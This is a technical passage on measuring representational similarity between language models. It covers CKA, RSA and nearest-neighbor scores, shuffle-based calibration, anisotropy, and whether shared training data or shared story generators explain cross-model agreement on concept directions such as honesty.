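Models A and B group the stories into the same three close pairs, so every story keeps its nearest neighbor and the local score (with $k = 1$) is 1. But model B puts the pairs in a different order, so their CKA is only 0.25. Model C keeps model A's order but changes the spacing. Its CKA with model A is 0.84, but only stories 1 and 6 keep their nearest neighbor, so the local score is 0.33.

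If we matched the stories at random, both measures would average 0.2. The CKA of 0.25 between models A and B is therefore barely above chance.

### Why wider and deeper models look more alike

The chance level of CKA rises with the width of the models, as Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed. Suppose that two models have unrelated activations, each varying equally in all $d$ directions. With $n$ texts, every entry of one model still has a small accidental covariance with every entry of the other. Squared covariances can't cancel each other out, so the $d^2$ of them add up to about $d^2/(n-1)$. Dividing by the expected size of the denominator gives a chance level of roughly

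$$\text{CKA}_{\text{chance}} \approx \frac{d}{d+n}.$$

With 1,000 stories, two unrelated models as wide as Llama-3.1-8B (4,096 entries) would score about 0.80, and two as wide as Gemma-3 1B (1,152 entries) would score about 0.54. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so $d$ should be an effective number of directions, which can be far smaller than the width. Still, when Gröger and colleagues compared vision models of different widths on the same 1,024 images, the score needed to beat chance rose with the models' combined width (correlation 0.88).

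Width also inflates the measured similarity between models that really are similar. If the true CKA is 0.25, say, the measured value provably approaches 1 as the models get wider and the number of texts stays fixed. In enough dimensions, a thousand random points are almost equally far apart. Each text then resembles only itself in both models, and that alone makes the two tables of similarities match.

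Mutual nearest neighbors avoids this problem because its chance level is $k/(n-1)$ at any width. With ten neighbors and 1,024 texts, that is about 0.01. RSA also avoids it, because it correlates only the similarities between different items and leaves out each item's similarity to itself. In simulations with unrelated data, RSA stayed near zero at every width. Width therefore can't explain why Qwen, Llama and Gemma have such similar tables of concept cosines.

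Searching for the best-matching layers also inflates scores, especially in deeper models, which have more pairs of layers to compare. Gröger and colleagues simulated two models using random numbers and found that the highest CKA between their layers was greater with 128 layers than with two.

Choosing the pair of layers with the highest rank correlation inflates the result more when there are fewer stories. Pairing each layer of Qwen3-8B with each layer of Llama-3.1-8B gives 1,152 pairs. If these pairs were independent and the models' rankings unrelated, the highest correlation would be about 0.10 with 1,000 stories, but nearly 0.7 with 20. The real inflation would be smaller because neighboring layers resemble each other.

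### Calibrating a score by shuffling

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects with one procedure, which works for any similarity measure with a known maximum:

1. Compute the score $s$ with the texts correctly matched between the models.
2. Shuffle the order of the texts in one model, so that each text's activation now sits beside the activation of some other text, and recompute the score.
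3. Repeat this at least 200 times. The shuffled scores form the null distribution, the scores the measure gives when there is no real correspondence to find.
4. Put the real score in with the shuffled ones, sort them, and take the value 95 percent of the way up as the threshold $\tau$.
5. Rescale the real score so that the threshold becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 1:

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\ 0\right).$$

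Suppose a wide pair of models and a narrow pair both have a raw CKA of 0.85. If the threshold is 0.80 for the wide pair and 0.50 for the narrow pair, their calibrated scores are 0.25 and 0.70.

A researcher who reports the best score over all layers has to repeat the same search in the shuffled runs. Each shuffle applies one new order to every layer of the model, and the researcher records the best resulting score. Correcting each pair of layers separately and then picking the best still leaves the reported score somewhat too high.

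Gröger and colleagues then repeated the comparison between language and vision models on 204 pairs. For each measure, they correlated the score with how capable the language model was:

| Measure | Correlation with capability, raw | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA without each item's similarity to itself | 0.65 | -0.01 |
| Fit after the best rotation | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbors, $k = 10$ | 0.85 | 0.84 |
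| Mutual nearest neighbors, $k = 100$ | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The global trend largely disappears because larger models are wider and deeper, which had raised their raw scores. The local measure needed almost no correction. The researchers conclude that the convergence is in local neighborhoods, and call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis. They also write that calibrated CKA shows no systematic increase with model size. That seems too strong given the remaining correlation of 0.45, though the version without self-similarities supports their claim.

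All 204 pairs were significantly more similar than shuffled pairs on both the global and local measures. The measures differed in how far the scores exceeded chance and in whether that excess grew with capability, neither of which a significance test shows.

Shuffling also can't separate similarity that models learn from similarity they have before training. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, untrained language models had a higher CKA than trained ones. An untrained model can give similar activations to texts that share many words, so two untrained models can agree on which texts are similar. Shuffling destroys this agreement along with any learned agreement, so the calibrated score counts both as real similarity. Ruling out similarity that was there before training requires comparing the trained models with untrained ones.

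### Is it neighborhoods or order that models share?

The local agreement is in which items are neighbors, not in how close they are. Gröger and colleagues tested this with a version of CKA that gives weight only to very close items. The raw scores were near 1 and the calibrated scores near zero, because under this weighting each item counts as similar only to itself in any model.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the important distinction is whether a measure compares exact distances, not whether it is local or global. The paper introduces a global counterpart to mutual nearest neighbors that also ignores exact distances. After calibration, this measure still showed convergence between vision and language models. When the distances had to match as well, agreement weakened at both scales and the trend with capability flattened.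 On this account, models share relations across the whole space, but not exact distances.

Other work disputes how far the original trend extends. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) reports that agreement under mutual nearest neighbors falls substantially when the dataset grows from about a thousand items to millions, and that newer language models don't follow the trend. Part of that fall is expected, because the ten nearest neighbors are the closest 1 percent of a thousand items but the closest 0.001 percent of a million. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) finds that newer models do follow the trend if the captions are clean and informative. It also finds that language and vision models agree much less with each other than models of the same kind do, so weak agreement between a language model and a vision model doesn't imply weak agreement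 between Llama and Gemma.

A test on language models alone fits the account that You and colleagues give. In *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) studied 75 behaviors, such as answering in a certain language or adopting a persona, in 14 instruction-tuned models. For each behavior in each model, they trained vectors, one per layer and the same for every input, that change the model's behavior when added to its activations. They then compared the arrangement of the 75 vectors in all 91 pairs of models, calibrating against shuffled behaviors.

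RSA between models of different families was 0.64. To see whether agreement rises with capability, the researchers rated each pair of models by how well the weaker one predicts Wikipedia text. The rank correlation between this rating and agreement was 0.68 under RSA, 0.40 under mutual nearest neighbors, and -0.38 under CKA. The negative correlation under CKA could be due to chance, since about 7 percent of random reassignments of the models gave one at least as negative.

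RSA showed the strongest trend even though it is a global measure that uses all the pairs of vectors, so a simple split between local and global measures can't explain the result. RSA keeps only the order of the cosines, which is unaffected by the vectors' lengths, whereas CKA uses inner products, so a few long vectors can dominate it. We would expect RSA to show a stronger trend than CKA if models increasingly agree on order but not on size.

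These vectors are trained on examples of the behavior rather than computed by subtracting averages. On nine behaviors in 18 models, trained vectors scored 0.68 on average for producing the behavior, while the best vector computed directly from activations scored 0.17. The trend with capability therefore may not carry over to difference-in-means directions from stories.

### When all activations point the same way

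Cosines have another weakness, which comes from anisotropy, the tendency of a model's activations to point in nearly the same direction. Jeong measured anisotropy as the average cosine between a model's activations on twenty short neutral sentences, such as "Today is Tuesday." Among his twelve models, the average ranged from 0.491 for the tuned Mistral 7B to 0.997 for the base version of Gemma-3 1B. At 0.997, the part that all the activations share is about 18 times as long as the part that distinguishes one sentence from another.

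This model's emotion vectors matched no other model's, not even those of its own tuned version. Jeong concludes that its cosines are mostly noise and that its low correlations don't show that the model arranges emotions differently. The second point seems right, but the cause of the noise is unclear. He subtracts the average over all emotions from each vector, which removes any component they all share, so such a component alone shouldn't spoil the comparison.

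Numerical precision may be part of the explanation. He ran every model with 16-bit numbers, and Gemma's calculations broke down from about layer 12 of 26. The vectors come from layer 9, where the numbers were still stable, but he suggests repeating the extraction at higher precision.

His first attempt at a correction was to subtract a baseline based on the anisotropy from every entry in a model's table, then divide the result by the table's standard deviation. As he points out, this can't change the correlation between two tables, because neither Spearman's nor Pearson's correlation depends on the entries' unit or zero point.

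A correction works only if the researcher applies it before computing the cosines. One option is to remove the directions along which activations vary most, as Sofroniew and colleagues did using neutral dialogues. Jeong instead recommends publishing each model's anisotropy and treating comparisons as unreliable when it exceeds about 0.95. Only the two versions of Gemma-3 1B exceed that value in his data, so the cutoff is based on a single model family.

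Anisotropy can also reorder stories if their scores are cosines. Suppose the honesty direction points partly along the component that all activations share. Story P's activation has a projection of 10.5 onto the honesty direction and a length of 100, so its cosine is 0.105. Story Q's activation has a projection of only 10.0, but its length is 90, so its cosine is 0.111 and it ranks higher. The ranking partly reflects the lengths of the activations. If something like sentence structure affects those lengths similarly in every model, the models' rankings will agree for a reason unrelated to honesty.

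Dot products don't have this problem, since the shared component adds the same amount to every story's score. With cosines, the researcher can subtract the average activation over all the stories before computing the scores. Standardizing the scores afterward won't help, for the same reason that rescaling a table of cosines doesn't.

### What should a story ranking have to beat?

A researcher can estimate chance agreement between story rankings by shuffling the stories, using random directions or using the directions of unrelated concepts, but these controls set very different standards.

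Shuffling one model's scores across the stories removes any relationship between the two models' rankings. With $n$ stories, the rank correlations after shuffling average zero with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n-1}$. For 1,000 stories, that is about 0.03, so any correlation above roughly 0.05 is significant at the 5 percent level. Two models would pass this test if they agreed slightly about anything that affects their scores, including the stories' length or genre.

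A stricter permutation test shuffles the honest stories only among themselves and the deceptive ones only among themselves. Gröger and colleagues recommend such restricted shuffles when items come in groups. If both models separate the two groups perfectly, the shuffled correlations average 0.75 with a standard deviation of about 0.008. A correlation of 0.77 would therefore be significant evidence that the models agree within the groups, though not necessarily about honesty.

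Scoring the same stories along a random direction in each model keeps the stories matched but removes the concept. Suppose both models represent the stories along the same ten independent axes, with equal variation along each. A direction is then a list of ten weights, and the correlation between two sets of scores is the cosine between the two lists of weights. For random weights, this correlation averages zero, but its standard deviation is $1/\sqrt{10}$, or about 0.32.

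A correlation of 0.5 is 16 standard deviations above zero when we shuffle 1,000 stories, but only 1.6 when we compare it with random directions. About 12 percent of random pairs would have a correlation above 0.5 or below -0.5. Even with a million stories, the standard deviation for random directions would still be 0.32, because the variation comes from which directions are drawn.

Ten axes may be too high an estimate. In the middle layers of the small transformers that Gabriel and colleagues studied, two directions accounted for nearly all the variation between texts. With two equal axes, the standard deviation would be 0.71, so random directions would often agree or disagree strongly.

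We can't tell from the average correlation how much individual pairs vary, because positive and negative correlations cancel. The random directions in the study of vision-language encoders averaged -0.003, but individual pairs could still have been far from zero.

Real concept directions are a stricter baseline than random ones because they tend to share broad contrasts, such as good against bad. A researcher can repeat the irrelevant-adjective control from the encoder study, with both models scoring the honesty stories for some other concept, or compare Llama's honesty ranking with Gemma's compassion ranking. If those two rankings correlate at 0.78, a correlation of 0.80 between the two models' honesty rankings is weak evidence that the models share anything specific to honesty. Feature Stories has 1,035 other concepts, enough to build a null distribution for either comparison.

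The calibration formula works with any of these distributions. Here is what it gives for an observed correlation of 0.80 with 1,000 stories. The last threshold is invented, and the others follow from the assumptions above:

| Control | Threshold (95th percentile) | Calibrated score |
|---|---|---|
| Stories shuffled across the whole set | 0.05 | 0.79 |
| Stories shuffled within each pole | 0.76 | 0.16 |
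| Random directions, ten equal axes | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Directions of unrelated concepts | 0.70 | 0.33 |

The threshold for random directions would be higher on a set that mixes honest and deceptive stories, because the stories would then differ much more between the two poles than along the other nine axes.

The control concepts should not be closely related to the concept being tested. If two models both represent honesty well, their scores should agree to some extent even when one scores the stories for honesty and the other for admitting error. Including such close neighbors among the controls raises the threshold and hides real agreement. The researcher can identify them from the tables of cosines and leave them out before computing any story correlations.

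## Could shared training data explain the agreement?

Shared training data probably explains some of the agreement between model families, but nobody appears to have measured how much for concept directions built from stories. Comparisons with shuffled stories and random directions can show that two models agree more than expected by chance, but not why. Finding the reason requires comparing models trained on different data, and most studies that do this use molecules, photographs or translated sentences instead of stories.

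### Four explanations and what they predict

The models may have been trained on the same documents. Developers of large models all draw on the public web, so a quirk of widely copied pages could affect every model.

The models may also have learned from one another. A developer can train a small model to imitate a larger one, which researchers call distillation, or train it on text that another model wrote. Training on another model's text can also happen by accident, when chatbot output ends up on the web and then in the next model's training data.

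The agreement could also come from the models' similar design or their shared task of predicting the next token. Or it could reflect the world that the text describes. If people lose others' trust when they are caught lying, any large enough corpus will link deception with distrust, whoever wrote it.

| Source of the agreement | Agreement should survive when | Agreement should drop when |
|---|---|---|
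| Same documents | the designs differ but the corpus is the same | the corpora have no documents in common |
| Learning from other models | one model learned from the other's output, or both from a third model's | both corpora predate chatbots and neither model had a teacher |
| Similar design and training task | the corpora differ | one model has a different design or task |
| Structure in the world | corpora, languages and even types of input differ | the test items concern something that one corpus barely covers |

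These explanations can all be true at once, and some tests don't separate them as well as they seem to. Two random halves of a web crawl share no documents but contain the same mix of genres, topics and clichés. Models trained on separate halves could therefore agree because both learned how people write about liars rather than how liars behave.

### What is known about the training text

Llama, Qwen and Gemma all have downloadable weights, but Meta, Alibaba and Google have not released the text they trained them on, so outsiders can't calculate how much the corpora overlap. Training data is better documented for scientific models. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares 59 models that process molecules, materials and proteins. It lists specific datasets for nearly every scientific model, but only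 "Internet" for the three language models in the set.

The best-known cases of models learning from other models are within families. Google trained gemma-2-9b to match the output probabilities of a larger model, and Alibaba used earlier Qwen models to write part of the training text for Qwen3. This could make a family more uniform, but it doesn't link Qwen to Gemma. Models also learn from other families. One of the language models that Edamadaka and colleagues tested is an eight-billion-parameter Llama model that learned from the outputs of DeepSeek R1, so it shouldn't be counted as independent of either Llama or DeepSeek. The amount of chatbot text that the Llama, Qwen and Gemma corpora picked up from the web is unknown.

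Gabriel and colleagues' comparison of five models allows a rough test, because two of them, Pythia-1.4B and Mamba-1.4B, were trained on the Pile, a public collection of text. If shared documents mattered most, these two should agree unusually well. But in the final layer, the four pairs that included Mamba were the weakest of the ten on both sets of texts. Pythia's nearest neighbors therefore matched those of every other transformer better than they matched Mamba's.

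Sharing a corpus therefore did not make up for the difference in design, at least in the final layer. But the gap between the two kinds of pair almost vanished three-quarters of the way through the models, and Gabriel and colleagues note that averaging over tokens may understate Mamba's agreement. The training documents could still matter, because all five corpora may contain many of the same web pages.

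### How much of the structure is already in the words?

In one check on his emotion vectors, Hollowell used the same stories and method to build a second set from Gemma's static embeddings, the fixed vectors that represent tokens before the network processes them. This second set reflects only which words the stories contain.

| | Static embeddings | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| First component and human valence ratings | 0.48 | 0.72 |
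| Second component and human arousal ratings | 0.18 | 0.67 |
| Share of variance, first component | 23.1% | 26.7% |
| Cosine between *afraid* and *scared* | 0.960 | 0.987 |
| Cosine between *joyful* and *happy* | 0.916 | 0.977 |

The table of cosines between emotions from Gemma's embeddings agreed with the table from layer 31 at 0.882. When Hollowell sorted the emotions into ten groups, the layer-31 groups matched the embedding groups with an adjusted Rand index of 0.481 and matched the groups from Claude, another company's model, at 0.547. On this measure, Gemma's layer 31 resembles Gemma's own embeddings almost as much as it resembles Claude.

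We can use the 0.882 to estimate how much agreement between two models might come from words alone. Suppose that a second model's emotion table also correlates at 0.882 with its static embeddings, that the two models' embeddings give identical tables, and that the models have nothing else in common. Their emotion tables would then correlate at about

$$0.882 \times 0.882 \approx 0.78.$$

Jeong's average agreement across model families was about 0.82 for a shorter list of emotions. Words alone could therefore produce most of that agreement. The median of 0.987 for Feature Stories is harder to explain this way, because each model's table would have to correlate with its static embeddings at about 0.993. Both estimates are rough, since Hollowell tested only one model and the studies used different concepts and stories.

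Structure in static embeddings can have two sources. Gemma may have learned similar vectors for *dread* and *terror* from its training text. But stories about being afraid and stories about being scared also use many of the same words, so their averages would be close even if every word had a random vector. Hollowell's check doesn't separate these two sources. Repeating it with random word vectors would show how much of the structure comes from the stories' vocabulary alone and so doesn't depend on shared training data.

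Arousal is the exception in Hollowell's table, and he concludes that the network has to build it itself. A correlation of 0.18 with the second component is weak evidence for this, though he may be right. His layer-by-layer analysis shows that through layer 26, arousal lines up better with the first or third component than with the second. He also cites earlier work that recovered human emotion ratings from static word vectors, even though arousal did not appear among the leading components. Arousal could therefore be present in Gemma's embeddings without being prominent. A direct test would be to predict the human arousal ratings from all the components at once.

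### Models trained on different languages

One way to rule out shared documents as the explanation is to compare models trained on different languages. *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space* (Zada, Nastase and colleagues, 2025) compares three BERT models, one trained only on English text, one only on Chinese and one only on French. BERT is an older type of transformer that learns to fill in missing words.

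The researchers gave each model the text of *The Little Prince* in its own language, divided into about 1,650 matching sentences, and averaged the activations over each sentence. For each pair of models, they used half of the sentences to fit a rotation from one model's activations to the other's, then correlated the rotated activations with the other model's on the remaining half. The correlation averaged 0.115 across all layers, relative to a baseline from untrained BERT models. It rose from 0.054 in the first layer to 0.154 in the late-middle layers, then fell to 0.116 in the last. The English and French models were generally more similar to each other than either was to the Chinese model.

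Neither shared documents nor copied chatbot text plausibly explains this agreement. Shared content is still a possible explanation, because books and encyclopedia articles are translated. English and French writers also share more literature with each other than with Chinese writers, which could explain the closeness of English and French, but so could the similarity of the languages themselves. Similar design isn't fully ruled out either, because the comparison with untrained models accounts only for similarity that the design produces before training. The same design could also lead the three models to similar solutions during training.

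The agreement is also weak, though it may be understated because a rotation in BERT's usual 768 dimensions has nearly 300,000 free parameters, which is a lot to estimate from 825 sentences. These correlations are between activations, so we can't compare 0.115 with the correlations of 0.8 or more between tables of concepts.

Feature Stories has stories in five languages, which would allow a closer test. Researchers could build the 1,036 concept vectors in an English-only model from the English stories and in a Chinese-only model from the Mandarin ones, then correlate the two tables of cosines. They would not need to rotate one model's vectors onto the other's or use matching sentences. If the correlation stayed near 0.98, overlapping web pages probably would not explain the agreement between Qwen, Llama and Gemma, though the two generators that wrote the stories still could.

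### Scientific models agree for different reasons near and far from their data

Edamadaka and colleagues found much evidence that models seem to converge in how they represent the world. Some of their models read a molecule as a string of letters, while others receive the 3D positions of its atoms. On small molecules, these two kinds of model agreed more closely than language and vision models had in any earlier measurement. Among models of materials, those that predicted a structure's energy more accurately also represented materials more like the best model in the set did.

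But for materials like those in the training data, the choice of dataset mattered more than the choice of design. eSEN models trained on the OMat24 dataset agreed more with models of another design trained on OMat24 than with eSEN models trained on a different dataset. We would expect this if shared training data explained the agreement. MACE-OFF, a model of small molecules, predicted energies well but agreed only weakly with the other strong models, so a model can perform well without sharing the common structure.

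When the researchers gave models trained on materials a set of large, complex molecules unlike their training data, the models grouped by design instead of by dataset. Their agreement on nearest neighbors fell, but their global agreement rose. Nearly all of them performed poorly on these molecules and represented almost the same limited information about them. Edamadaka and colleagues conclude that the models converge on a crude representation that leaves out important chemistry.

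High agreement on unfamiliar inputs can mean that models are failing in the same way. For example, two language models' honesty scores for a set of server logs could agree closely because both scores track the length of the log and neither measures honesty. Before interpreting the correlation between models on a new type of text, a researcher should check that each model's direction still separates honest examples from deceptive ones.

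The datasets behind these scientific models are specific and often quite distinct, whereas the text corpora behind Llama, Qwen and Gemma probably overlap heavily. The three language model families may therefore be more like scientific models that share a dataset, which showed the strongest agreement. If so, studying more web-trained models wouldn't show how much of the agreement depends on web data. Training also pushes the scientific models toward the correct value for a molecule's energy, but no comparable measurement exists for how honest a story is.

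### What the 162 vision models can show

By contrast, vision research seems at first to show that training data makes little difference. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) ran 162 models on 22,248 photographs of objects. They summarized each model's table of similarities between photographs with 50 dimensions, such as one that is high for animals or one that is high for food. They then matched the dimensions of every pair of models and gave each dimension a universality score, near 1 if it recurs in all the other models and near 0 if it recurs no more often than expected by chance. The highest score was 0.54, while repeat runs on a single model reached a median of 0.84.

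Mahner and colleagues tested the effect of training data by averaging the scores within each model and comparing models that were otherwise similar. Six models trained on the standard ImageNet collection scored about the same as six trained on a much larger version of it. Seven models with the same design and task but different web-scale datasets had more similar scores than seven models drawn at random. They conclude that neither the scale nor the choice of training data makes a substantial difference.

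With six models per group, the first comparison could only reliably detect a very large difference, of around 1.8 standard deviations. The result also doesn't show whether shared data explains the agreement, because each model's score averages its matches with all the other models. Suppose two equally large groups of models were each trained on their own dataset, and models matched at 0.4 within a group and 0.1 between groups. Every model would then have a universality score of about 0.25, so the two groups would look the same on this measure even though the dataset completely determined which models agreed closely. The comparison shows that no dataset tested there made its models agree unusually well, on average, with the other models. A test of shared data would compare pairs of models that share a dataset with pairs that don't.

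Two other results from the study suggest that training data and training task both affect universality. In a set of four models that differed only in their training images, the one trained only on faces had a universality of 0.056, compared with 0.102 to 0.106 for those trained on diverse objects. Identical training data doesn't guarantee much agreement, because universality also varied widely among 25 models with the same design and images but different tasks. It was highest for classifying objects and lowest for removing noise from images, a difference of 0.125.

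Most of the dimensions that models share are ones people can name. When volunteers looked at the top photographs for a sample of dimensions, they saw no common theme in 78 percent of the least universal dimensions, compared with only 4 percent of the most universal. Further training on human judgments of similarity also raised universality in eight of nine models. Both results are consistent with the models learning from a shared visual world, but also with the agreement coming from people's choices of photographs, labels and tasks. The researchers note that most of their models were built for tasks that humans find useful.

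The vision results make it more plausible that language models share broad, nameable concepts without sharing every detail, but they provide little evidence about honesty in particular. Animals and food look different in photographs, so a vision model can learn to separate them from the pixels. A lie is often worded like a true statement, so a language model has to use the rest of the story to tell which it is.

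### What controlled training runs would isolate

The cleanest evidence would come from training language models specifically for the comparison, changing one thing at a time:

| The two models have in common | They differ in | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus and design | Random seed | The highest agreement to expect |
| Design, and the kind of text | Documents (random halves of one corpus) | The effect of particular documents |
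| Design | Kind of text, such as news or fiction | The effect of genre and topic |
| Corpus | Design | The effect of design |
| Design, with no training | Random seed | Agreement that needs no learning |

The first row is the baseline, because even two models that differ only in their seed won't agree perfectly. Suppose such a pair has a story correlation of 0.85. If two models trained on separate halves of the corpus had a correlation of 0.84, the particular documents would make almost no difference. If the correlation were 0.60 instead, much of the agreement would depend on training on the same documents.

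Several studies use parts of this design. *Lost but not erased* (2026) trains speech models on one language and then another to see whether the first leaves traces. The researchers use RSA on 500 recordings to judge how completely a model has adapted, and compare the result with a ceiling set by pairs of models trained only on the second language with different seeds. *Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations* (2026) trains ten small GPT models for each of three training objectives, using the same model design and text throughout. Comparing the 45 pairs within each objective with pairs across objectives isolates the effect of the objective. The researchers estimate the uncertainty by leaving out one model at a time.

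*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) trains three model designs, including Mamba, with several seeds each, and correlates the models' predictions rather than their activations. *Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* (2025) treats task overlap and data overlap as separate causes of similarity, since the same text can be used for different tasks, such as writing in different styles. *Convergence Without Understanding* cites that work as evidence that both kinds of overlap make models more similar.

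For small models, the comparison in the first row of the table might not require new training. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* cites PolyPythias, a collection of fifty training runs of small language models. A researcher could build an honesty direction in each of several models that differ only in their seed, then correlate the resulting story rankings.

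The last row of the table is the most confusing in practice. In vision, Mahner and colleagues found that untrained networks scored near the bottom of their scale. In language, *Convergence Without Understanding* found that untrained models were more similar to each other than trained models were, and not only when measured by CKA. On average, two untrained models shared 59 percent of their five nearest neighbors, compared with 44 percent for trained models. The paper concludes that training makes models less similar, and that the remaining similarity reflects shared design and shared data statistics.

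That conclusion seems too strong. The same paper reports a CKA of 0.944 for the middle layers of trained models, above the 0.864 for untrained models. The result therefore seems to depend on which layers are averaged.

*Convergence Without Understanding* also reports a CKA of zero at the embedding layer and infers that overlapping vocabulary isn't responsible for the agreement. Gabriel and colleagues found very high agreement at the same layer. The zero probably arises because *Convergence Without Understanding* uses only the last token of each problem. If all the prompts end in the same token, they all have the same starting vector at that position, so CKA has no differences between prompts to compare. Story scores, like Gabriel and colleagues' measurements, average over all the tokens, so the zero doesn't rule out an effect of vocabulary on story scores.

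An untrained baseline for the story test would use the same stories and the same method, but in copies of Llama and Gemma with random weights. Any agreement between their honesty rankings could come only from the models' design and the words in the stories. Together with the ceiling from different seeds, this gives a scale for the real correlation:

$$\frac{\rho_{\text{observed}} - \rho_{\text{untrained}}}{\rho_{\text{seeds}} - \rho_{\text{untrained}}}.$$

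If the correlation were 0.50 between untrained models (the floor) and 0.90 between models trained with different seeds (the ceiling), a correlation of 0.80 between Llama and Gemma would be three-quarters of the way from floor to ceiling. This scale measures how much learned agreement the two families have, but testing whether that agreement depends on shared text requires the rows for models trained on different corpora.

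### Do models converge on reality or on how people write?

Even if models agreed no matter which corpus they were trained on, their agreement might not reflect reality. *Reality and Practice*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, accepts that models converge but disputes that they must be converging on the world itself.

The argument starts from the mathematics that Huh and colleagues used to support the Platonic representation hypothesis. They compare models only through tables of similarities between items. They also analyze an idealized model that learns which items tend to occur together, and show that its similarities approach a quantity called pointwise mutual information:

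$$\text{PMI}(a,b) = \log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}.$$

Here $p(a,b)$ is how often $a$ and $b$ occur together, and $p(a)\,p(b)$ is how often they would occur together by chance. Suppose that 1 percent of passages mention a liar, 1 percent mention someone avoiding eye contact, and 0.1 percent mention both. The two then occur together ten times as often as they would by chance, so their PMI is log 10, or about 2.3.

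The PMI would be 2.3 whether liars avoid eye contact or novelists merely write as if they did. Psychologists have found that averted eyes are a poor sign of lying, but models trained on similar novels would all still link the two. Both the similarity tables and the PMI describe relations among items in the data. *Reality and Practice* therefore treats the claim about an underlying reality as an addition that the mathematics doesn't require.

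The paper instead offers a reading based on Wittgenstein's later philosophy. On this reading, categories are useful ways of compressing experience, and their members resemble each other as relatives do, without all sharing one feature. Words and images correspond because people use both in the same activities, within physical limits. Models therefore converge on a system of use as it stands at one moment in its history. If this reading is right, models trained on text from different centuries should arrange the concepts of honesty and loyalty differently if the practices around those concepts have changed. This prediction could be tested, although the paper's abstract doesn't propose a test.

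The best reply is that the world constrains how people use words. People write about thunder and lightning together because the two occur together. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) describes an experiment by Aho and colleagues that used co-occurrence to build one set of vectors from words and another from images. Given two new words and two new images, a program matched them by comparing their relations to known concepts. It was right about 80 percent of the time with 21 known concepts and 90 percent with 83, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Relations among words therefore carry information about relations among things in pictures.

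*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) adds evidence about how models use these relations. For each word, it finds the vector that most increases a model's tendency to produce that word. A single rotation fitted on some of the words approximately maps a language model's vectors onto a vision model's, including for words left out of the fit. Adding a rotated word vector to part of an image also changed which object a vision-language model reported there. That last result is not fully independent evidence, because vision-language models also learn from text.

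This reply is evidence against the idea that models learn only habits of writing. It doesn't show that they converge on reality itself, because people also decide what to photograph and how to label it. Ramidi and Scharp accept that a common structure persists across text, images, sound and brain recordings, but they reject the Platonic conclusion. The structure might come from the algorithms that produce the vectors, from the way human brains process information, or from the environments that humans live in on Earth. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but also says there is no consensus on what the models are converging toward.

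*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) describes a weaker version of the hypothesis that avoids most of this dispute by leaving the nature of the underlying reality open. The paper also raises a difficulty that affects concept directions, known in philosophy as the disjunction problem. If a direction responds to both honesty and formal prose, it might represent honesty, or it might represent "honesty or formality". Two models could match perfectly in either case, so their agreement can't show which is correct. The paper suggests looking at how a model uses a representation in a task, as well as which inputs produce it.

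The philosophical dispute matters less for honesty than for molecules. A molecule has the same energy however people talk about it, whereas honesty is partly a matter of how people judge one another, so a model that has learned those judgments may have learned much of the concept. But those judgments can be wrong. If every model has learned from fiction that liars look away, the models will agree with one another while misjudging liars who don't.

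## Could the stories and prompts produce the agreement?

The stories and prompts could produce a good part of the agreement. In the studies with the highest agreement, every model reads the same stories in the same prompt format, and nobody appears to have measured how far agreement falls when models get different stories or prompt formats. The available checks, which test one model at a time, suggest that a direction depends little on a story's language or a few telltale words, somewhat more on who wrote the stories, and possibly a great deal on whether the model reads the text or writes it.

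### The same author for every model

All the stories for a concept pair in Feature Stories come from one short description, which the researchers drafted with help from language models and then finalized. Every model's direction comes from those stories. If the test stories come from the same collection, every model's direction is built and tested using the same description, author and prompts.

This makes the comparison partly circular. Suppose the generator nearly always illustrates honesty with an employee who admits a mistake and feels relieved, and deception with one who hides a mistake and grows anxious. Llama, Qwen and Gemma could then all learn a direction for confession and relief. They would rank new stories from the same generator in nearly the same order, even if none of their directions could detect honesty in a blunt friend or deception in a cheerful liar.

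Writing both stories from one setup removes part of the problem. For each concept in Qwen3-8B, Scherbakov and colleagues computed a second direction for the situation that its two kinds of story share. This direction is about as long as the concept direction but nearly at right angles to it, so the usual setting of the honesty stories should have little effect on the honesty direction. But the subtraction can't cancel anything that consistently differs between the poles, such as the relief.

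One of the two generators, Qwen3-235B-A22B, also comes from the same developer as one of the readers, Qwen3-8B, so half of the stories may be unusually familiar to that reader. This is a poor explanation for agreement between Qwen and Llama, because a habit that only Qwen3-8B picked up would make its rankings differ more from Llama's. Directions from Qwen's stories and DeepSeek's also differ about as much in Qwen3-8B as in Llama and Gemma, so there is little sign that familiarity affects Qwen3-8B's directions. Generator habits that all three readers pick up are a bigger concern.

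### Changing the language, genre or author

To test whether a direction depends on one kind of story, Scherbakov and colleagues left out one language, genre or generator at a time. They built a direction from the remaining stories and used it to classify the omitted ones. They also compared it with a direction built only from the omitted stories. The table gives the range of medians over three models:

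| Omitted group | AUROC on the omitted stories | Cosine between the two directions |
|---|---|---|
| One of five languages | 0.997–0.999 | 0.947–0.959 |
| One of ten genres | 0.999–1.000 | 0.914–0.920 |
| One of two generators | 0.993–0.998 | 0.865–0.873 |

A direction built without any fables still separates fables almost perfectly, so the directions don't depend on the conventions of one genre. But each kind of change does move the direction, and a change of author moves it most, by about 30 degrees. These shifts are larger than sampling error would produce. Two random halves of the full collection give directions with a cosine of at least 0.994, and sampling error in these smaller groups would probably still leave the cosine around 0.98.

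Even using a different generator to write the stories is a limited change, because both generators received the same description, instructions and two example outputs (a Russian speech and a Japanese diary). Given the same inputs, they may well produce the same plot.

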